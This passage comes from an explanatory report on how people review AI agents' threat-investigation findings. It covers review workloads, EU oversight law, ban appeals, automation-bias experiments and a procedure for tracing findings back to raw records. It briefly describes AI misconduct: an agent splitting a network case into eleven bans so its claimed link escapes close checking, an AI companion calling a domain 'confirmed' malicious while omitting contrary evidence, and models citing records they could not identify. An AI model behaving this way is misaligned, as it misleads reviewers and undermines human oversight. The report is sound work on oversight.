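The most serious actions in the table also call for separate checks by two people. A second reviewer who has seen the first one's verdict may simply agree with it. Marcoci and colleagues found that one person's rating of a report poorly predicts another's.

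For an invented week of 1,000 findings, the plan might look like this.

| Proposed action | Findings | Time for review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 610 | 12 minutes for each of 30 sampled | 6 |
| Restrict | 240 | 5 minutes each | 20 |
| Ban one account | 120 | 30 minutes each | 60 |
| Ban a network | 25 | 3 hours each | 75 |
| Refer to the police | 4 | 2 hours each for two people | 16 |
| Name a state | 1 | 20 hours in all | 20 |
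| Total | 1,000 | | 197 |

The plan fits within 200 hours only because nobody reads 580 of the findings, and it has little slack. If the number of proposed network bans doubled to 50, the team would need another 75 hours. It would then be safer to restrict the accounts and delay the bans than to halve the time spent on each network.

Someone also has to decide which row a finding belongs in. If the agent that wrote the finding also proposes the action, it effectively chooses how closely a person will check its work. An agent could split the bridge case into eleven separate bans. Each account would then get a 30-minute check, but nobody would check the supposed link between them. Fixed rules can prevent some of this. For example, any finding that connects two or more accounts could count as a network, and any finding that names a person or organisation could go to a second reviewer.

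How much checking a finding needs also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. That is about 580 a week, far too many for two people to spend two hours each on every report. But 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A person can confirm such a match much faster than a claim about who runs a network. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued before. There is more reason to check these carefully because there is no known file to compare them with.

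Some cases can't wait for a full review. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), companies that host users' content must notify the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, according to the summaries in *All DSA Articles*. One person could check the main record immediately and send the report, while a second checks the other records and corrects the report if necessary.

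### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed of the main legal rules on human review, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks", the principle behind the table of actions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in police and border work where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

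The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain kinds of law enforcement, border control and hiring. An agent that finds suspicious accounts for a chatbot company probably isn't on it, but one that helps the police weigh the evidence in a referral might be.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2028 for some other high-risk systems, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

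Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force and applies to private companies and public bodies that handle personal data. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A ban that closes someone's business could be significant enough, though the loss of a free chatbot account may not be. Under European guidance quoted by Green, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", so approval by a reviewer who lacks the time or authority to reject a ban may not count.

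EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains that the European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, which is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026.

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, to give users at least six months to complain about a ban, free of charge. The smallest companies are exempt. A platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 20 doesn't require anyone to check the original ban. It also may not cover much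 of a chatbot company's work, since private conversations aren't published. Anthropic reports under the DSA only for certain features of its Claude.ai service.

### Wrongful bans and what appeals reveal

In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That figure covers decisions about posts as well as accounts, and very few of them can have followed a full threat investigation.

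Anthropic's figures are more relevant because they count only banned accounts. The table combines the company's latest figures with those from its January 2026 and February 2025 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
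| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became more willing to reverse its decisions.

They also can't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If their bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, since innocent users have much more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. Still, a company that assumes every unappealed ban was right will underestimate its mistakes.

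Appeals also need reviewers. Anthropic received about 15,300 appeals a week in the first half of 2026. If a person spent twelve minutes on each, the work would take about 77 full-time staff, so saving time on the first check can just move the work to appeals.

A person who checks an appeal can repeat the original mistake. *Angry, confused and worried about police* (BBC, 2025) describes a former teacher in London whom Instagram banned in May 2025 over alleged child sexual exploitation. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked its parent company, Meta, about the case. He was afraid the police would come to his door. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans they considered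 wrong, but Meta denied that there was a wider problem with accounts. These complaints can't establish how common mistakes are, but they show how much harm a reversible action can do. Another user, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules.

Independent reviewers often can't check a ban. Appeals Centre Europe issues non-binding decisions on disputes between users and social media platforms under the DSA. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), by March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which over 5,000 were within its remit. It asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Hughes (2026), the Centre's head, wrote in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking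 Up* that platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide it. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases where it received the content. In most of the others, it could only issue a default decision in the user's favour, without knowing whether the ban was right.

The 35% comes from a small group of cases that users chose to dispute, so it isn't the error rate for all suspensions. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. A company that bans an account because of an AI-written finding should keep the raw records at least until the appeal period ends, or the second reviewer will have only the agent's account of what happened.

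### Whether required review protects anyone

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can point to the person who approves each decision. This creates a "false sense of security" and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

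The argument applies fairly well to a threat investigation team. If 1,000 findings get 12 minutes each, the company can truthfully say that a person approved every ban, and a reviewer who misses a mistake may get the blame for a workload that someone else set. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green noted that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly told IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

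One reply is that checking a threat finding can be easier than overseeing the systems Green had in mind. A reviewer can open message 713 and see whether it contains a staff rota, whereas an official who sees a defendant's risk score can't look up whether the defendant will reoffend. This reply applies only to the factual parts of a finding. The reviewer must still judge whether Quillmere runs the accounts, and may defer to the agent on that.

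Appeals offer some evidence that people do disagree with decisions when they can see the material. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions where it could review the content, including decisions to leave posts up. But unlike an investigator who has already approved several well-organised cases from the same colleague that morning, its staff work for a separate organisation and start with a complaint that gives them a reason to doubt the platform.

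Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act answers this criticism by naming automation bias in Article 14. The Act makes the company that provides the system mainly responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but its causes also include the setting in which people use the system, such as their workload. Telling reviewers about the bias doesn't give them more than 12 minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI.

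Green would still allow human oversight, but he would have an agency show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. A private company has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it can do the rest. In the formula for the value of a review, this means measuring *c*, the chance that a reviewer notices a mistake, before counting the review as a safeguard. If *c* is close to zero, the company should let the agent propose fewer serious actions, because more approvals of the same kind would achieve very little.

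## Reviewing a verdict the AI has already given

The chance that a reviewer notices a mistake, *c* in the formula for the value of a review, depends partly on what the reviewer sees first. An investigator who opens the bridge accounts with no label has to work out what their users are doing. If an agent has already labelled the accounts a probable residents' group, the investigator starts with an answer and needs a reason to reject it.

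### How automation bias works

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong flag, for example by banning a novelist the agent mistook for a propagandist. The reviewer may also overlook what the agent didn't flag, such as the public relations firm's twelfth account.

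Medicine has some of the best measurements, because later tests show who really had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious new AI product that the radiologists believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital's real product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment shows that the bias can be strong, but not how often it does harm.

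*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI product and tracked readers' eyes. Ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme examined the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with AI that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also searched less, fixing their eyes on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, but a drop of about 6% probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

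The same readers coped better when the AI wrongly marked something on a healthy mammogram. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the images. Readers can inspect and reject a specific mark, but they have no hint of where to look when a mark is missing.

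Reviewers are more likely to trust an AI that flags nothing if it has been reliable before. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser is quoted warning that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update changes its performance. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports a similar effect with simulated security alerts. People who saw a run of correct recommendations early on began to accept them almost automatically, while those who saw an early mistake kept overriding the AI even after it improved. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it is weak evidence for how large the effect is.

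Wrong "harmless" verdicts are also rare in most real queues, because few alerts are real threats. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's "harmless" verdicts is wrong, and a reviewer reads 50 of them a day. The reviewer will see one mistake every 20 working days on average, and will correctly agree with the agent about a thousand times in between.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer with 12 minutes for a case that needs two hours is in much the same position, because they don't have time to check most of the evidence. But few of the recent experiments varied how much time people had, so the size of the effect in threat investigations is unknown.

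### Microsoft's randomised trial

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent is the closest test of automation bias in security work. It also produced the figure of 6.5 times as many true positives per analyst minute. The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts established that 11 were malicious and 82 were harmless.

The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. Bono gave ten malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict, each with a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email, and gave five harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict in the same way.

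Each of the 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails. Twenty-three had correct verdicts (four malicious and 19 harmless), and the other two were planted errors, one of each type. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) got the emails in random order and no AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. Bono also told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.
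- The "Blind" group (59 people) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The paper compares the errors of the Aware and control groups.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the verdict | Analysts wrong, without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "harmless" | 46% | 17% | Yes |
| Wrongly "harmful" | 54% | 48% | No |
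| Correctly "harmless" | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Correctly "harmful" | 12% | 18% | No |

Each analyst saw only one wrong "harmless" verdict, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about 9 of 52. In terms of *c*, analysts caught 83% of these emails on their own but 54% when the agent had already called them harmless.

Still, the verdicts helped with the ordinary harmless emails, of which the control group wrongly flagged more than a third. Bono's scoring gave four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. On the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, an analyst who always agreed would have scored 19 points. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 and the control group about 15.7. Deferring to the agent on these emails was therefore a good strategy under these rules, and not necessarily a sign of laziness. By the same arithmetic, a missed attack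 would have to count about 14 times as much as a false alarm before unaided judgment of those emails scored higher.

### Separating the order of the queue from the verdict

The 6.5-fold gain assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that about 12% of emails are malicious, and that nobody reads the emails the agent calls harmless. The gain falls to about 3.1-fold when 20% of emails are malicious and a less accurate agent finds 80% of them, with 80% of its "malicious" verdicts being right. Bono also measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of an analyst's flags that are right with the share of malicious emails the analyst finds. The score rose by 77% with the perfect agent and by 48% with the less accurate one. With the less accurate agent, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms.

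Bono credits 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue" and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. This split comes from comparing the Aware and Blind groups only on emails the agent had flagged. The 83% is therefore mostly the time saved by skipping the rest of the queue. Sorting alone doesn't reduce the reading for an analyst who goes through all 25 emails, but it does bring the attacks to the top, which matters if someone is about to click on one.

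For the missed attacks, the trial doesn't separate the effect of sorting the queue from the effect of showing the verdicts, because the Aware group had both and the control group had neither. The Blind group's miss rate would show how much of the gap came from sorting, but the paper doesn't report it. Position alone probably explains little, since the email wrongly judged "harmless" came on average about 15th or 16th in the sorted queue and 13th in the random one. Sorting might still have led people to relax, even without visible verdicts, because a run of obvious attacks was followed by a run of dull newsletters.

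### Whether analysts rubber-stamp the agent

Bono concludes that the analysts weren't approving "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They approved wrong ones at nearly the same rate as the control group mistakenly flagged the same sort of email, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

The trial is too small to establish this. With about 50 people in each group, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, so the verdict might have made analysts slightly more careful or much more credulous. Extra time also doesn't show that they reached their own conclusions, because a person can spend it looking for evidence that confirms the verdict.

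For a company that bans accounts, the absolute figure matters more than the difference. Analysts who saw the verdict, the explanation and the email still approved 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. The mammogram readers were better at rejecting false marks with AI than without, so people can be sceptical of flags, but there was no sign of this in the phishing trial.

### Whether to close harmless verdicts unread

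Bono also recommends that teams close emails the agent labels harmless without reading them, as Microsoft's product already does. Bono argues that reading these emails takes a lot of time and that analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway.

But the Aware group caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. Closing those emails unread would have missed all of these attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates to 20 of its queues, which contain 500 emails, 100 of them malicious.

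| Emails the agent calls harmless | Emails read | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 100 | about 30 | about 11 |
| Read them with the verdict visible | 500 | about 19 | about 64 |
| Read them with the verdict hidden | 500 | about 13 | about 144 |

Closing the emails unread looks reasonable for ordinary phishing. Reading the other 400 with the verdict visible catches about 11 more attacks, but adds 53 false alarms and a lot of work. If the agent were perfect, reading them would catch no more attacks. The last row is more speculative because it uses error rates from the control group, whose analysts worked through a random queue.

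The trade-off is worse for serious threats. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attacks on a computer network. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. An automatic policy isolated the target of any confident "malicious" verdict, closed every alert judged "benign" and left the rest to a person. It cut reviews from 76 a day to 6 and the median time to 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks. About two of its 16 daily actions were against something harmless, such as an engineer dealing with an incident.

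If the team closes cases without reading any of them, it also can't tell whether the agent misses 1% of operations or 30%. A wrongly banned user may appeal, but the owner of a propaganda network won't report that the agent wrongly cleared it. As a compromise, the team can close most of the cases unread and have a person read a random sample with the verdict hidden. In the example above, a sample of 40 of the 400 closed emails would contain about two of the agent's 20 misses, and the analyst would probably catch at least one.

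### How far the trial's results apply elsewhere

The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. The agent had correctly identified all ten of the disguised attacks before Bono swapped the verdicts, so the emails contained detectable warning signs. An email that fools the agent might also fool analysts, whether or not they see its verdict. If so, reading the closed pile would catch fewer attacks than the table suggests.

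The set of emails was also small. All the malicious ones came from a pool of 11, and the wrong "malicious" verdicts covered only five harmless emails, which may have looked unusually suspicious. The control group, who saw no verdicts, called those five malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails. A different five could have changed the result on rubber-stamping.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the recommendation to close harmless cases unread matches how the product works. That is a reason to want an independent replication, although Bono did publish the 46% miss rate, which is unfavorable to the product. The trial also lasted only one sitting. Analysts who have used an agent for a year and rarely seen it fail may check its verdicts less than people who first used it that day and knew its error rate.

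### Other experiments

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups with 21 master's students who had a background in security. Eleven worked without a language model and ten could use any model. Both groups did six tasks, such as spotting phishing, ranking passwords and choosing a response to suspicious logs. The students with a model did better on the easier tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised one legitimate message as safe, compared with 18% of those without a model. On a hard question about defence strategies, however, several chose a plausible but wrong answer.

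The students who used a model also gave more similar answers. They left out some measures that students without a model suggested, such as fingerprint login. Two reviewers who start from the same AI-written draft may likewise overlook the same things.

Pekaric and colleagues also found that, among the students with a model, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress did much better on the tasks. They suggest that resilient people are better at using AI critically. The evidence for this is thin, since only ten students had a model and their questionnaire scores were nearly identical (the standard deviation was 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30). The researchers also didn't plant any errors, and students could choose when to consult the model. The study is a useful source of ideas about automation bias but doesn't measure it.

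AI findings can also keep a tired reviewer working. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied people who check AI-generated video adverts at the company Anoki. Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the AI findings, compared with 26% for the same adverts when the findings were hidden. One reviewer who worked without the findings marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts but 12% in the last 20, and the median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's marking held roughly steady when the findings were visible.

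Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct and how many came from trusting the AI too much. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, though in a separate test fewer than half of its flags were right. But the reviewer's decline over time is a reason to be cautious about hiding the AI's output all day.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a legal experiment. People checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the benefit of its correct advice outweighed the harm from the mistakes they accepted. Each decision concerned one stated requirement, which is probably easier to check than a general verdict that an account is harmful.

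### Judging before seeing the verdict

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt automatic agreement. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), earlier research shows that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But the paper also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

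AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which it made almost no difference whether radiologists saw the AI's advice before or after making their own reading. Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations, and made 30% of the AI's recommendations slightly wrong. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendations in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own reading first, they still switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

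How sure people are of their first answer may matter more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 occasions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. A hasty first judgment therefore offers little protection against deferring to the AI, and a reviewer needs enough time with the records to form a view they can defend.

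Judging first also leaves a record of the reviewer's initial answer, a benefit these experiments don't measure. With that record, a team can see when a reviewer changed an answer to match the agent and can send the case to someone else. Pesapane and colleagues recommend documenting the first impression for much the same reason.

A team can also split the case into smaller questions and withhold the agent's answers to them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right but didn't help significantly when it was wrong. That imbalance didn't appear when people answered parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. For the bridge accounts, the team could ask a reviewer to identify the holder of an internet address, without telling them that the agent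 has named Quillmere.

### Hiding confidence, warning people and training them

An agent can express confidence to the reviewer through a number or through its tone. In the simulation by Malamas and Koutras, people accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some gave the tone as their reason. This is a good reason to remove phrases such as "clearly malicious" from verdicts.

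The case for hiding confidence scores is weaker. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research in which displaying a model's confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model. That only works if the scores are accurate, and a language model's stated confidence may not be. A team should probably hide the scores until it has compared them with the outcomes of past cases.

Telling people how often the agent is right isn't enough. Bono gave the Aware group accurate-sounding figures, and they still missed 46% of the attacks that the agent called harmless. The wording may be part of the problem. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the same error rate in two forms, and stressing the risk of error reduced the AI's influence more than stressing its accuracy did. "One in 20 of these verdicts is wrong" may therefore work better than "95% correct",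 and the change is easy to try.

General training also has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. For some of them, serious errors had been inserted into its suggestions, and those physicians reasoned significantly worse than the ones who got suggestions without errors. The course didn't prevent this effect, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

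### Contrary evidence and explanations

Asking for the strongest evidence against a verdict has better support. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal social media posts under German law. One group saw a single AI-suggested legal category with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several categories with none selected, and a third had no AI. When the AI made mistakes, people who saw both sides chose the right category more often than people who saw one recommendation. People who saw the single recommendation decided faster when the AI was right.

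The task was close to content moderation, and the planted errors included both plausible and irrelevant suggestions. But participants chose a category for a post, whereas an investigator must decide whether accounts belong to an operation at all. Asking the reviewer, rather than the agent, to find contrary evidence avoids objections that are easy to dismiss, but it takes longer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance, although people found the most effective methods frustrating. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is a more elaborate way to make people consider why a conclusion might be wrong.

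The findings on explanations seem to conflict. Pesapane and colleagues halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to about 18%, by adding heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, so practice may have helped. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), by contrast, wrong suggestions misled both tutors and members of the public, whether the AI gave a label alone or with written reasons or highlighted text.

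The effort of checking may explain much of the difference. Across five earlier studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A radiologist can look at highlighted tissue in seconds. But a fluent paragraph about why an account seems suspicious gives the reader more to believe and makes nothing quicker to check. Likewise, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

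Security workers have the same difficulty. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations and found that the burden of verifying output was one of the main limits on how much autonomy teams gave the models.

"Harmless" verdicts are especially hard to explain in a way an analyst can check. In Bono's trial, the agent explained one "malicious" verdict by citing a fake DocuSign notice and its link, which an analyst could inspect. For a harmless email, it wrote that the analysis had found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can't confirm without repeating the search. A better explanation would list what the agent opened and what it didn't. In the bridge case, such a list would have shown that the triage agent never opened message 713 or the address registry, so the reviewer would have known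 where to start.

### Putting the remedies into a review

No experiment has tested these remedies together on a threat investigation, but the evidence suggests a reasonable order of work for the bridge accounts. The reviewer first gets the accounts, the login log and a sample of messages, without the agent's verdict or score. After reading them, the reviewer writes down a provisional judgment and how sure they are of it. This first step should take a fixed share of the review time, perhaps a third, so that it doesn't become a formality.

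The software then shows the agent's verdict, the records behind it, the records the agent didn't open and the strongest evidence against the verdict. If the reviewer switches to the agent's answer, they name the record that changed their mind. Finding the agent's reasoning convincing isn't enough. If they switch without naming a record, the case goes to a second reviewer, who doesn't see either verdict.

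This takes too long to do for every case. A team could use it only for network bans, police referrals and public accusations, along with a small random sample of the cases the agent closed. For a temporary restriction on one account, it's probably enough to remove the assertive wording and put a link to the most important message beside the verdict. Reviewers who judge without the agent's help should also work in short sessions, because the advert reviewer's attention faded quickly.

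## Tracing an AI-written finding back to the evidence

A reviewer who changes a verdict because of a record needs to know that the record contains what the agent reported, and sometimes the two don't quite match. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) includes a sample investigation in which a university SOC's AI companion looked into a computer that had contacted a suspicious web domain. The companion checked the domain on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the internet address behind it. The companion attached these results to its report, but in its summary it called the domain a "confirmed" control server for malware and left out the clean result for the address. The conclusion may still be right, but anyone who read only the summary would think the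 evidence was stronger than it was.

### The procedure

To trace a finding, the reviewer works backwards from the conclusion:

1. Split the finding into separate claims and mark the ones that carry the conclusion.
2. Open the raw record behind each marked claim.
3. Read what comes before and after it.
4. Search for relevant records that the agent left out.
5. Rerun the query behind any count that matters.

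The finding on the bridge accounts already lists its claims in a table. If an agent writes in ordinary paragraphs, the reviewer has to make the list. To decide which claims to mark, the reviewer can ask whether the company would still take the same action if the claim were false. If 190 of the comments had appeared on social media instead of 212, the company would still ban the accounts. If the staff rota in message 713 belonged to a different firm, the company would have much less reason to name Quillmere.

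The reviewer should then fetch message 713 from the log by its number, because an agent's excerpt may be incomplete or may come from another message. A claim can also be true without any support in the file. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with logs from AI agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agents had listed the inputs they were relying on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers asked two language models which stored record each label referred to. In 28 of the 64 cases, the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, because nobody could identify the record without a table linking labels to records, which the researchers had withheld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a record anyway in 26 of those 28 cases and happened to be correct in 22. GPT-5.6 Luna named one in 21 cases and was correct in 12.

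Anyone who scored those answers only for accuracy would have passed most of them. A real investigation has no answer key, so the reviewer can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one only by looking for the link. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, but each model still got 15 of the full 64 wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. A team can use a program like this to check that every cited line exists and that every quotation matches it word for word, which leaves the reviewer more time to think about what the records mean.

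An accurate quotation can still mislead without its context. Suppose that in message 712 the same user mentions doing occasional design work for Quillmere. The rota in message 713 is genuine and the agent quoted it correctly, but the user looks more like a freelancer with several clients than a member of Quillmere's staff. It makes sense to read the whole conversation around a quoted message, and to check what else happened on the same account and internet address around the time of a login.

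Searching for omitted records is harder, because the finding doesn't cite them. The reviewer can start with the agent's transcript, which lists the searches and what each one returned. Banstola and colleagues' companion logs every tool call for the analyst to review. The reviewer then runs the searches that a sceptic would want. For the shared logins, the reviewer looks up every account that used the two internet addresses in March, including accounts outside the eleven. If another two hundred people used them, most with no interest in the bridge, the addresses probably belong to a shared network.

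Searches that return nothing need particular care. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from real steps in a staged attack. One design, which chooses each search based on the previous result, wrongly dismissed 30.3% of the attack alerts when at least one search had returned a record, but 98.6% when none had. The agents were treating an empty result as evidence of innocence, though a wrong date range or a misspelt name could equally have caused it. A reviewer can test an empty search by using it to look for something that is definitely in the log. If the search can't find that either, its failure to find the suspect isn't evidence of innocence.

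To check a count, the reviewer should write a new query from the claim, since rerunning the agent's query would repeat any mistake in it. The total of 640 comments might include duplicates, or be too low because a tool limits how many rows it returns. It also depends on the agent's judgment about which messages were written in a resident's voice, so the reviewer should read a random sample of those messages. If 20 out of 20 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If 60 out of 60 are correct, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

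### What to do when time is short

A reviewer often can't do all of this. The table adapts the procedure to the review times suggested earlier for a temporary restriction, a ban on one account and a ban on a network. The choices are based on judgment, not experiments.

| Time | What to check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The one record that would do most damage to the finding if it were wrong, and the messages around it | Whether the agent left anything out |
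| 30 minutes | The record behind each marked claim, and one search for contrary evidence | Most counts, and claims that don't affect the action |
| 3 hours | All five steps for the marked claims, and the record that ties each account to the rest | Most individual messages |

It is usually better to check one claim properly than to skim seven. Skimming shows only whether the agent's account is consistent, which it nearly always is, not whether the records support it. Reviewers who open only the most important record will miss mistakes elsewhere, so they should also open one or two others at random. If a marked claim is wrong, reviewers should send back the whole finding, because an agent that misread one record may well have misread others. Correcting only that line would also suggest that someone had checked the rest.

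The finding should also go no further than what the reviewer has checked. If the reviewer confirms the shared logins but doesn't check the rota, the company can ban the eleven accounts without naming Quillmere, and can mark the claim about the firm as unchecked.

### The Hugging Face investigation

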